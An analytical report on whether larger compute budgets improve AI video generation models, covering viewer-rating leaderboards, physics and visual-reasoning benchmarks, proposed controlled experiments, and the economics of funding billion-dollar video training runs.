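Release dates would distort the line even with perfect disclosure, because newer models benefit from better methods and data as well as more compute. Sora shows how large this effect can be. The middle of Epoch AI's range for Sora Turbo is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the estimate for MAGI-2's pre-training. Arena's top 15 doesn't include MAGI-2, but MiniMax H3 is on both boards and allows a rough comparison. Artificial Analysis gives H3 1,159 points for text-to-video with sound, close to MAGI-2's four-task average. On Arena,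 H3 has 1,456 points, at least 249 more than Sora, so viewers would prefer H3 to Sora at least 80 percent of the time.

If MAGI-2 is about as good as H3, it is much better than Sora and may have used a tenth of the compute. That ratio is uncertain because the low end of Epoch AI's range for Sora Turbo is about the same as the estimate for MAGI-2. Still, a chart of viewer ratings against compute that includes these two models could easily slope downwards.

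Comparing two versions of a model released together removes most of the effect of time. On Arena, Seedance 1.0 Pro ranks 38th and Seedance 1.0 Lite 46th, and Kandinsky 5.0 Video Pro ranks seven places above its Lite version, as expected if the Pro models used more compute. But the order of the LTX-2.3 versions differed between two leaderboards, and in mid-2026 Veo 3.1 was only 5 points ahead of Veo 3.1 Fast. Companies use such labels for price and speed as well as size, and a fast version may be a large model trained to generate in fewer steps. Without the number of active parameters and the training data for each version, these pairs can't show how much ratings change with each tenfold increase in compute.

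Public tests that vary only compute or model size and report human votes seem scarce. OpenAI's clips compare models this way but don't include votes. HPC-AI Tech came closer to a measurement when it tracked Open-Sora 1.2 during training and found that validation loss and VBench scores both improved consistently, but VBench is an automated score. The model was also small. *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024) lists it at 1.1 billion parameters and 35,000 H100-hours, or $70,000 at $2 an hour.

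### Tests that would isolate compute

A developer could measure the return to compute by training a series of models that differ only in compute. It might train four, each with four times the compute of the one before, and use its scaling laws to choose the best size and amount of data for each. All four would use the same mix of footage and captions, the same autoencoder and the same post-training. They would then generate clips from the same prompts, with the same number of steps and no upscaler, and viewers would compare the clips blind. If the largest model took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about as much as MAGI-2, training all four would cost about $1.9 million at $2 per H100-hour.

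Collecting enough votes would be a minor problem. When viewers are split almost evenly between two models, measuring the rating gap to within 10 points takes about 4,600 votes, which agrees well with the margins on Artificial Analysis' boards. The largest of the four models would have 64 times the compute of the smallest, so viewers would rate it 238 points higher if ratings rose 132 points per tenfold increase in compute, but only 40 points higher if they rose 22. A few thousand votes would easily be enough to distinguish these two outcomes, provided they covered many prompts. The prompts should range from easy to hard, because a gap can disappear when both models handle a scene well. Counting the votes separately for each kind of prompt would show where viewers notice the effect of more compute.

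Testing several points in one training run would take less compute than training a separate model for each, but the developer would need to branch off at each point and finish training with a falling learning rate before generating any clips. OpenAI doesn't appear to have done this. Without this step, the early checkpoints look worse than models planned for the same compute budgets, which makes the return to compute look too high.

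ByteDance could have tested the effect of size alone by also training the 100-billion-parameter model on the same footage for the same number of tokens. That would have answered the question its engineers argued about, but it would have used scarce chips on a model the company didn't want to sell. This is presumably why commercial developers rarely run such tests at full scale.

Sand.ai already has both base models, so it could learn a good deal without any new pre-training. It would only have to apply each model's post-training to the other and submit all four combinations to the same leaderboard, using the same upscaler.

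| | Preview's post-training | Flagship's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Preview's base model | 998.5 | to be measured |
| Flagship's base model | to be measured | 1,150.3 |

The two known ratings would need measuring again, because the upscaler would change. If the Preview's base model rose to 1,100 with the flagship's post-training, about 100 of the 152 points would come from post-training and about 50 from the larger base model and its data. The other missing combination might give a different split, for example if a large model learns more from the same post-training. Part of the gain would then come from combining the two, and no single number for compute would be right. Separating the effect of compute from the choice of footage would still take another training run, with a model of the flagship's size trained on three times as much footage in the Preview's original mix.

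## Whether larger models learn physics and solve visual problems

Viewers comparing two clips of a falling book can't measure its acceleration, so a high rating is weak evidence that a model has learned how things fall. Researchers test physics separately by comparing generated motion with real or simulated motion. To test visual problem solving, they might, for example, give a model a picture of a maze and ask for a video of the solution. Some report that recent models can do things earlier ones couldn't do at all. Such new abilities would be a more valuable return to scale than better-looking clips.

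### When a gradual gain looks like a new ability

A pass-or-fail score can make a gradual gain look like a new ability. Smaller models may seem unable to do a task at all, when in fact each larger model does it somewhat better than the last.

Take a puzzle in which the model must mirror a coloured pattern by filling in 25 cells, and one wrong cell fails the whole video. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the share of wrong cells, and errors in different cells are independent.

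| Compute | Cells correct | Puzzles passed at first attempt | Passed at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | 7% | 53% |
| 100 | 95% | 28% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 53% | over 99% |

The share of correct cells rose modestly with the first tenfold increase, from 80 to 90 percent. In the last column alone, the ability seems to appear at that point.

Pass-or-fail scores are the right measure of usefulness, since a maze path that crosses even one wall does not solve the maze, but they are a poor basis for forecasting. To show that a larger model has a really new ability, researchers need to see a jump in a score that gives partial credit, as well as in the pass-or-fail score.

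### Veo 3 and tasks nobody trained it for

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the main case for new abilities in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). "Zero-shot" means the model had no training aimed at the task. They gave Google's Veo 3 an image and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video carried out the instruction. They generated 18,384 videos.

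The researchers surveyed Veo 3's abilities broadly by trying 62 tasks 12 times each and judging the results themselves. The tasks included sharpening a blurred photo, showing how objects float, removing objects from a pile in a workable order, rolling a burrito and sorting numbers. They took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model can do a task, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it does it reliably.

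That standard is generous, because a model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 46 percent chance of at least one success in 12. Twelve failures are also weak evidence, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22 percent.

Seven other tasks were measured quantitatively. Given ten attempts at each maze, Veo 3 found a valid path at least once in 78 percent of five-by-five mazes, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2. Asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 produced the right number in up to 93 percent of cases, again with ten attempts, while Veo 2 did about as well as guessing. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised model. Veo 3 could handle visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but both versions did worse than guessing on reflections and rotations.

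The maze result may be less sudden than it looks. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, success rates of 14 and 78 percent within ten attempts correspond to about 1.5 and 14 percent for a single attempt. If a typical path takes ten moves, the chance of getting each move right rose from about 66 to 82 percent. These figures are rough, since some mazes are harder than others, but they suggest that the newer model is more reliable at something its predecessor could already partly do.

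Prompt wording also matters a great deal. On the symmetry puzzles, which require every cell to be right, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and by 64 for random patterns. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. Their Veo 2 results are a lower bound for the same reason, so better prompts could shrink the gap between the two models.

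The gap also doesn't measure a return to compute. Google announced the two models about five months apart, hasn't disclosed the training compute of either, and may well have changed the data and methods.

### What Sand.ai reports for MAGI-2

Sand.ai makes a similar claim with less evidence. *MAGI-2* reports "early emergent behaviors we did not train for explicitly" and attributes them to scaling the model, data and training systems together. Sand.ai has not yet released its technical report, so the claim rests on the company's own account, and outsiders have no published test to repeat.

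The clips that open the announcement don't settle whether the model has abilities that Sand.ai "did not train for explicitly", because they show features that Sand.ai built it to have. One is a 30-second take that moves through the styles of five famous paintings, and others show reference images, timed cuts and video editing. The phrase "did not train for explicitly" is also easy to satisfy, because four trillion tokens of footage contain many things that nobody chose to teach.

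Sand.ai could test the claim by giving MAGI-2 and its Preview the same prompts and the same number of attempts. Outside graders would score partial success without knowing which model made each clip. A clear improvement over the Preview would be interesting, though post-training could explain some of it.

### Simulated balls and blocks

The most careful evidence against larger models learning physics comes from *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at ByteDance and two universities. They trained small video models from scratch on simulated balls that roll at constant speed, collide or fall in an arc, because motion this simple can be measured exactly. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. The researchers varied the model size from 22 million to 310 million parameters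 and the dataset from 30,000 to 3 million videos.

For speeds and sizes within the training range, increasing model and dataset size brought the error close to the lowest level that could be measured. The velocity error for a rolling ball fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest, while the measuring method alone has an error of 0.010.

Outside that range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error inside the range, and scale didn't help. Over two successive tenfold increases in data, the middle-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A still larger model with 456 million parameters did no better.

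Further tests suggest that this happens because the models copy the closest training example instead of applying a rule. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model given a slow ball sometimes made it reverse direction for no reason. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball turned it into a blue square. In all 1,400 such mismatches tested, the model kept the colour and changed the shape.

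Results for new combinations of familiar objects fell between these extremes. Kang and colleagues used scenes that each contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which allows 70 combinations. They kept ten combinations out of training and had people mark the generated videos that broke the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Parameters | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
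|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

All four models trained for the same number of steps on the same number of clips per step. The first three therefore used the same compute, and the drop from 67 to 10 percent came entirely from more varied footage. The last two rows differ only in model size. The larger model has five times the parameters and used somewhat less than five times the compute, once attention is included. Its failure rate on new combinations was 10 percent, compared with 24 percent for the smaller model.

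Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone isn't enough for a video model to discover physical laws. This limit may matter less for commercial models if they train on so much footage that few ordinary scenes lie outside their range. The experiments partly support this possibility, because the models filled gaps inside the training range well once the gaps were narrow enough. A model trained at very large scale might therefore get common scenes right without learning any physical law, and still fail where footage is rare.

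The models were also small, with 22 million to 456 million parameters. MAGI-2 has about 60 times as many active parameters as the largest of them. Bigger models might start to extrapolate, but these results give no evidence that they would.

### Realism and accuracy in filmed experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests full-sized models on a similar question, using real footage. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, consists of 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, each filmed twice from each of three angles. A model receives the start of a video, either a single frame or up to three seconds, and generates the next five seconds.

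Four measures compare the generated video with what happened in the real experiment: where things moved, when they moved, how much they moved in each place, and how closely the pixels match. The researchers scaled the total so that two real takes of the same experiment score 100, which allows for chance differences, such as in how a domino falls.

The best of eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, even though its videos looked the most real. When a multimodal language model was asked to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. For the other models, it was right at least about 75 percent of the time.

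Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy (*r* = −0.46), but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in either direction to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. Sora also lost points for cutting to new scenes when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of physics. One clear case is enough to show that a model can look convincing and still predict badly, and the study does provide that.

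### Where scores stand in 2026

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the record on the original Physics-IQ test has since risen to 62.6. The record-setting method steers generation with a separate world model, so part of the gain comes from extra compute at generation time. Rädsch and colleagues also found faults in 57.6 percent of the test's samples, including prompts that left out necessary information and stray movements in the reference videos. They corrected these faults and changed the scoring, so their results aren't comparable with the old ones. The table gives their corrected scores for six models, using the test's original prompts and improved ones.

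| Model | Parameters | Original prompts | Improved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | undisclosed | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 8.3 billion | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14 billion | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 16 billion | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | undisclosed | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | undisclosed | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Among the three models of known size, the smallest scores highest with improved prompts. Size therefore doesn't explain the differences in their scores. The comparison also doesn't show that increasing size lowers scores, because the models come from different companies and were trained on different footage.

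Sora 2's results suggest that these scores may not reflect training alone. It scored 40.6 with the original prompts in October 2025, but only 16.0 in December, and the score was the same in April 2026. The October figure comes from a single run, but repeated runs of the same model usually differ by only a point or two, so OpenAI must have changed something about the service. The drop was larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

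*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the newest physics test. It states the gravity, friction or starting speed in the prompt, then runs a simulator with many different values to find the one that best matches the generated motion. This method gives errors of 1 to 4 percent on correct videos. The lowest errors among ten models were more than ten times as large.

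The models barely responded to the stated values. When a prompt specified the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², objects generated by MiniMax-H3, the best of the models on gravity and friction, accelerated downward at 11.8 m/s², a little faster than they would on Earth. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' claim about copying, since nearly all footage comes from Earth.

Li and colleagues also tested models on pairs of scenes on either side of a tipping point. In one pair, a slow book leaves a can standing and a faster book knocks it over. MiniMax-H3 was right in 67 to 70 percent of individual scenes, but it got both scenes in a pair right only 19 to 23 percent of the time. Random guessing would get both right about 25 percent of the time. The model probably often generated the same outcome regardless of speed. A version of Wan 2.2 did best on pairs, with 42.1 percent right. The automatic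 judge agreed with human judges only 79 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests visual problem solving with 27 kinds of task, including mazes and untying knots. Each video's score is a grade for reaching the goal multiplied by a grade for obeying the rules on the way. A video that reaches the goal but breaks one of four rules once would score 0.875, compared with zero on a pass-or-fail test. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had the highest overall score, 51.0 out of 100. Other scores included 44.4 for MiniMax-H3, 44.0 for Kling 3.0, 36.7 for Sora 2 and 32.0 for Veo 3.1.

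These scores don't measure how close the models are to solving visual problems in general. The researchers accepted a task only if at least one current model solved a trial version and at least one failed, which pushes scores towards the middle. The tests also omit some recent models. Neither VGI-Bench nor *Physics-IQ Verified* includes Google's Gemini Omni Flash, whose preview *Sci-VBench* (2026) dates to June. A later version of that model now leads Arena's viewer ratings.

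Models that do better on physics don't seem to do better at solving visual problems either. The three models that appear in both tests rank in opposite orders. HunyuanVideo-1.5 beats Wan 2.2 and Sora 2 on filmed physics but comes last of the three on visual tasks. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results suggest there is no single "visual intelligence" score that rises with compute.

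### Does any test isolate compute?

No public test appears to isolate the effect of model size in a commercial model. The closest is a comparison by Kang and colleagues of models with 90 million and 456 million parameters, trained on the same footage for the same number of steps. It covers only those two sizes, both far smaller than current products.

*LikePhys* (2025) covers more models and measures how often each one assigns a higher likelihood to an impossible clip than to a possible one. It reports that this error falls steadily with model size and is less strongly linked to the amount of training data. But the models differ in data as well as size, so this is a correlation across products and not a controlled experiment.

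Developers may also train specifically for physics. Ma and colleagues, for example, rewarded physical plausibility when they trained their robot-video models. If such a model does well on a physics test, the reward may be the reason. Similarly, Li and colleagues reduced a model's errors without a larger pre-training run by fine-tuning it on a small, well-chosen dataset of 72,000 simulated videos. The errors fell even on kinds of interaction that they had left out of training.

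The design of the network may matter as much as its size. In a row of dominoes, each fall depends on the one before, yet an ordinary diffusion transformer processes all frames in parallel. *S2PD* (2026) compares such models with ones that work out the frames in sequence, using the same model sizes and training budgets. The sequential models did better across games and physical simulations, and more training data didn't fix the parallel models' shortcomings. VGI-Bench points to a related weakness, which is that later denoising steps mostly polish the first guess and seldom correct its mistakes.

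A proper test would take little compute at small scale. For example, Besnier and colleagues could have their driving models of different sizes continue clips of braking cars, and check whether the models with lower loss also make smaller errors in the cars' speed.

### How much comes from the language model

Ethan He, who worked on Cosmos and Grok Imagine, thinks most improvements in the quality of generated video come from language models, according to ZenML's summary, *Building Production Video Generation and World Models at Scale*. Developers train video models on extremely detailed captions, so a short prompt is unlike anything in the training data. Given only "a cat", a video model may produce a motionless cat on a white background. A language model therefore rewrites the prompt first, adding what the cat does, where it is and how the scene develops. In Cosmos, this language model was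 larger than the 7-billion-parameter video model. In newer systems, a language model also plans a long video, calls a video model for each clip and edits the results together.

If Ethan He is right, some of the abilities credited to video training come from another model, which required its own training compute. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that Google's service rewrites prompts before Veo 3 receives them, and they think the solutions to the Sudokus probably came from the rewriter. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which a generated apple may fall because the model has learned about falling or because the prompt describes the fall.

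The opposing view is that training on video builds a world model, an internal representation of how scenes change. Motamed and colleagues describe the argument that a model has to account for how objects move and fall to predict the next frames of a video, much as a language model picks up grammar by predicting text.

There is some evidence inside the networks that video models learn physics. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) partly separated physically plausible from implausible videos using only a model's intermediate calculations, even when the video was still mostly noise. Visual quality didn't fully explain the difference. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) finds the same kind of signal in the intermediate layers of three small video models throughout denoising. Its subtitle suggests that such models "know more than they show". But a model doesn't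 necessarily make good use of a signal that researchers can detect in it. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current models capture regularities that accompany physics but don't enforce its laws. It leaves open whether training on video can ever be enough.

Neither side can explain everything. The models that Kang and colleagues trained worked from frames alone, so no language model can take credit for their near-perfect results within the training range. Wiedemer and colleagues also checked that Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve their mazes from the image. (It beat Veo 3 on small mazes when they supplied the maze as text, so this check depends on the format.)

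Better prompts raised Sora 2's corrected Physics-IQ score by 11 points. Most of the gain seems to have come from clear instructions, such as keeping the camera still, rather than from reasoning about physics. Rädsch and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8, a strong language model, expand the improved prompts for Cosmos3-Nano, but this raised the score by only about one more point.

The results from *PhysResponse* are harder to reconcile with Ethan He's view. Some of its prompts state what should happen, and the best model still got both halves of a pair right less than half the time. A language model can work out that the can should fall, but the video model still has to generate that motion. His claim is more convincing for planning, staging and storytelling than for motion.

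### An experiment that would separate the two

A developer could train two video models on the same mix of footage, one with ten times the compute of the other, and test both on pairs like the book and the can. Each test would begin with a few frames of real movement, so that the speed is visible and nobody has to state it. The text would come in three versions:

- a neutral description of the scene with no hint of the outcome
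- a prompt expanded by a small language model
- a prompt expanded by a strong language model that receives the same frames and predicts what happens next

With the neutral text, only the video model can work out whether the can falls. If the larger model does much better here, it has learned some physics from video training. If both models do equally badly until the strong language model supplies the outcome, Ethan He is right that the intelligence comes from the language model. The larger model might also benefit more than the smaller one from a correct prediction, which would mean the extra compute improved its ability to carry out a plan.

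Training the two models with 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cost about $1.5 million at $2 per H100-hour, and changing the prompts would add very little. The developer should grade partial as well as complete success. It should also test speeds that are rare in the training footage, because a model that copies familiar cases could pass every test at common speeds.

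## Whether billion-dollar video runs will be funded

A video run that costs $1 billion at today's prices would take about 700 times as much compute as MAGI-2's pre-training. Developers could reach that scale gradually, at the pace that training compute for language models has grown, or one rich company could do it in a single step. Either way, whoever funds the run has to expect the model to be worth more than any other use of the chips.

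### When the trend reaches a billion dollars

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth in training compute of the largest models at 4.6-fold a year. An older study of the limits to scaling, also from Epoch AI, uses about fourfold. At a steady rate, the time to reach any target is

years = log(target ÷ start) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The target is 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The starting point is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP based on MAGI-2, or 10<sup>25</sup> based on the middle of the range for Sora Turbo. At 4.6-fold growth a year, getting from 10<sup>24</sup> to the target takes 4.3 years (log 700 ÷ log 4.6).

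That calculation holds the price of compute fixed, but $1 billion will probably buy more FLOP each year. According to Epoch AI, spending on the largest cluster triples every year and training runs get about 20 percent longer, which together make a run 3.6 times as expensive. The rest of the 4.6-fold growth in training compute, a factor of about 1.28, comes from hardware that does more arithmetic per dollar, so the price of a FLOP falls by about 22 percent a year.

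| Starting compute | Yearly growth | Years to 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Years to a $1 billion run, with falling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 4-fold | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 5-fold | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4-fold | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 5-fold | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Counting from December 2026, the last column gives dates from January 2030 to September 2032.

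GPU rental prices don't fall steadily, and H100 prices have risen over the past year. At October's $2.74 an hour, $1 billion buys only about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so at 4.6-fold growth, training runs would reach that cost about two months sooner. With GB200s rented at $3 an hour, they would reach it about four months later. The choice of starting point affects the date much more than either price.

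The higher starting point is doubtful. If OpenAI had increased its video compute 4.6-fold a year since releasing Sora Turbo in December 2024, it would now be training with about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, at roughly $300 million a run, but it closed the product instead.

### Why video may not follow language models

Epoch AI's trend follows the largest training runs, which have mostly produced language models. Epoch AI expects spending to keep tripling until 2030, partly because AI revenue has recently grown at a similar pace. Video revenue has been less steady. Kling's revenue more than tripled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to over 850 million yuan, but brokers expected no growth in the third quarter, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*.

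The few published video runs don't show such growth either. Training Movie Gen took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2024. At 4.6-fold growth per year, that would have risen to about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after two years, yet MAGI-2 took first place on a leaderboard after training with roughly 10<sup>24</sup>. This is weak evidence about the field, because MAGI-2's developer, Sand.ai, is much smaller than Meta, and Google and ByteDance may have trained far larger models without disclosing it.

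Video compute could also grow faster than the trend, because the largest companies already own enough chips. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Written off over four years, it would cost $50 billion a year, and a billion-dollar video run would occupy it for about a week. Even in the conservative scenario, with a $30 billion cluster, the run would take about seven weeks. Epoch AI concluded in an older study that training runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, nearly 300 times the target here, will probably be feasible by 2030. So a company such as Google could go straight to a billion-dollar video run if it wanted to.

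### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI decided against using its chips for video and announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a deeplearning.ai article, cites reports that the company moved the compute to coding and business products after the app's daily users fell from about a million to under 500,000. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI also ended a planned partnership with Disney worth about $1 billion.

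Sora may come back under another owner. On 13 October The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to let a start-up adapt the model and sell it as a tool for professional film-makers. The start-up's founders are the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora head Bill Peebles and Dropbox's former finance chief Sujay Jaswa. 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up and that neither side had commented publicly. It was still unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights (its trained parameters).

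Little had changed by November. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), published on 3 November, says that OpenAI seems about to restart Sora, but mentions no signed deal.

The revival would be better evidence of demand for video models than of demand for larger runs, because a start-up with Sora's weights could skip most of the pre-training. But The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reports that the founders want to train their own models and have been talking to investors. The amount they raise will be better evidence than the Sora deal of whether larger runs will be funded.

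### What Seedance and Kling could pay for

Seedance earns more than 1 billion yuan a month, or about $2 billion a year, according to press reports cited in DoNews' *别再管豆包收费了，Seedance正在疯狂吸金* (2026). Tan Dai, the head of ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, told reporters that every published figure is too high. He hasn't given his own figure, but he told 36Kr that Seedance brings in more than half of Volcano Engine's revenue from selling access to models.

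The profit on those sales is just as uncertain. Cheng cites a press report of a 70 percent gross margin and practitioners' estimates of 90 percent, and Tan again says the real figure is lower. A manager at Coze, ByteDance's platform for building AI agents, told the Chinese outlet 光锥智能 (in an article republished by DoNews) that selling only the model makes no profit and can lose money.

Seedance's disputed revenue figure of 1 billion yuan a month is about $147 million at 6.78 yuan to the dollar. If 70 percent of that were gross profit, ByteDance would need just under ten months to earn back a $1 billion run. With half the revenue and a 50 percent margin, it would need 27 months. Seedance 2.0 came out in February and version 2.5 followed in the summer, so a model may have only about half a year before its successor replaces it. ByteDance would also have to pay for experiments. At MiniMax's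 ratio of R&D compute to final runs, a $1 billion final run implies about $4.4 billion of R&D compute, or about two and a half years of Seedance's revenue even if the disputed figure is right.

A run ten times larger than today's is much easier to justify than a billion-dollar one. The highest earlier estimate for Seedance 2.0's final run was $39 million, so a run ten times larger would cost $390 million. At a 70 percent margin, the disputed revenue would cover that in under four months. The business could support a big increase in training compute, but a billion-dollar run would still be a bet on future growth.

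Kling has less revenue but has recently raised a lot of money. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI raises nearly $3 billion in funding* (2026) reported the round in July, and DoNews reported that Kling had received about 19.8 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) by the time the round closed on 30 October. If Kling spent all of it on R&D compute and divided it as MiniMax does, final runs would get about $660 million, spread over several models, so the whole round wouldn't pay for one billion-dollar final run and the experiments behind it.

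The terms of the deal also limit how long Kling can lose money. 界面新闻's *估值180亿美元！快手可灵AI融资30亿美元，腾讯阿里等加持* (2026) reports that investors can demand their money back, with 8 percent simple interest a year, if Kling hasn't listed on a stock exchange by 30 October 2031. Five years of interest would bring the repayment to about 28 billion yuan. Kling lost 1.9 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 1.1 billion, and DoNews cites a forecast that it won't break even in any quarter until the end of 2028.

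Kling's parent, Kuaishou, could pay for a large run out of its own funds. It had 127.2 billion yuan available at the end of September, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). But its chief executive told analysts that third-quarter adjusted profit was only 790 million yuan, according to ITBear's transcript, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026). At that rate, a billion-dollar run would cost more than two years of profit.

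General models have begun to compete with video models for some customers. DoNews describes people using Claude Opus 5.5 to make promotional videos by writing code, finding material and adding a voice-over, in one case for $2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate 3D software such as Blender. These methods suit animated graphics and explainers, where customers often change the wording or colours, which are easy to edit in code. They don't replace realistic footage of people, but each customer who switches to them makes a separate video model harder to fund and gives developers another reason to use their chips for general models.

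### Chips

The companies best able to pay for a huge video run also have the most profitable other uses for their chips. According to Cheng, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, largely because of coding. That is more than 20 times the disputed revenue figure for Seedance. Decisions about chips depend on the profit from each additional GPU-hour, which no company publishes, but OpenAI's choice suggests it expected other uses to be more profitable than video.

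A company's priorities can delay a model even when money is available. Kuaishou's leaders made revenue an important goal for Kling in 2025, and Cheng reports that this reduced investment in the next model. Seedance's success changed their minds and was the main reason they made Kling a separate company that can raise its own money.

每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026) puts Kuaishou's planned capital spending for 2026 at 26 billion yuan ($3.8 billion), up from about 11 billion in 2025, mainly for computing power for Kling and its other large models. If Kuaishou spent all of that on chips and wrote them off over four years, they would cost about $1 billion a year. A billion-dollar training run would therefore use all of those chips for about a year. ByteDance plans to spend more than 200 billion yuan, and on the same assumptions its chips could complete the run in about seven weeks.

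Kuaishou has already made most of this year's purchases and plans to lease more of Kling's computing power in future, which a US rule could make harder. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It would affect Kling only if Kuaishou leases chips abroad, and Kuaishou hasn't said where it will lease them. Moonshot, a Chinese developer of language models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to leased chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

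Companies could free up Nvidia chips for training by serving their users with Chinese-made ones. An entrepreneur told 36Kr that generating video needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than running a language model, so cheaper Chinese-made chips can do it.

### Footage

Licensing good footage may come to cost more than the compute. By the earlier estimate, a model with 200 billion active parameters would need the equivalent of 3.7 million hours of 720p video to use up 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the illustrative price of $100 an hour, licensing it would cost $370 million. If FLOP prices fall by 22 percent a year, $1 billion will pay for about 3.5 times as much training by early 2032, and the same model would need 13 million hours. The licences would then cost $1.3 billion, compared with $1 billion for the training run.

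A developer could avoid much of this by enlarging the model, repeating footage or training on longer clips, which take more attention compute per hour of video. Repetition worked well in the driving study, though only for a small model. None of these options adds the variety that Kang and colleagues found important for new combinations of objects.

Developers may also have to pay for material they now use without permission. Six Hollywood studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted work after a Seedance 2.0 clip showed likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* described the dispute as unresolved. A settlement that set a price per hour of footage would make costs easier to forecast, and a ban on training without permission would favour companies that own film libraries or can afford to license them.

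### When video has no budget of its own

Luma raised $900 million, partly for computing power. It plans to train one model on language, images and video together, which takes much more compute. Its chief scientist, Song Jiaming, said in KrASIA's *Luma AI draws Saudi backing to pivot toward multimodal foundation models* that Ray3 might be Luma's last traditional video model.

If a director finds after a shoot that an overhead shot is missing, an ordinary video model can produce one from a description, but it will probably put the actors and props in the wrong places. Song argues that a model that had learned from all the material together could first reason out the layout from the other shots. He expected the rest of the field to move the same way in 2026, but that has happened only in part, since Kuaishou and Sand.ai still sell Kling 4.0 and MAGI-2 as video models.

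Developers of language models have their own reason to train on video. Epoch AI estimates that images, video and audio could triple the data available for training. A company short of text might therefore add years of footage to a general model's training data, even if it never plans to sell generated video.

When one model is trained on both text and video, nobody can say exactly what the video part cost. For example, a joint model might cost $2 billion to train, with 60 percent of the arithmetic going to video tokens. A text-only model with the same language skills might have cost $1.5 billion, and a video-only model that makes equally good clips might have cost $900 million. The video part would then have cost $1.2 billion by its share of the arithmetic, $500 million as an addition to the text-only model, or $900 million as a separate model.

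| Way of measuring the cost of video | Amount |
|---|---|
| Video's share of the arithmetic | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of a separate video model of the same quality | $900 million |
| Extra cost of adding video to the text model | $500 million |

A journalist could use the first row to report a billion-dollar video effort, while the company's finance department might use the last to approve the project. Only the first amount comes from the run itself. The other two depend on models that nobody trained, so estimating them would require scaling laws for joint training. Updates to the shared parameters also serve both video and text, because what the model learns from a video of a falling cup may improve its text answers about falling cups.

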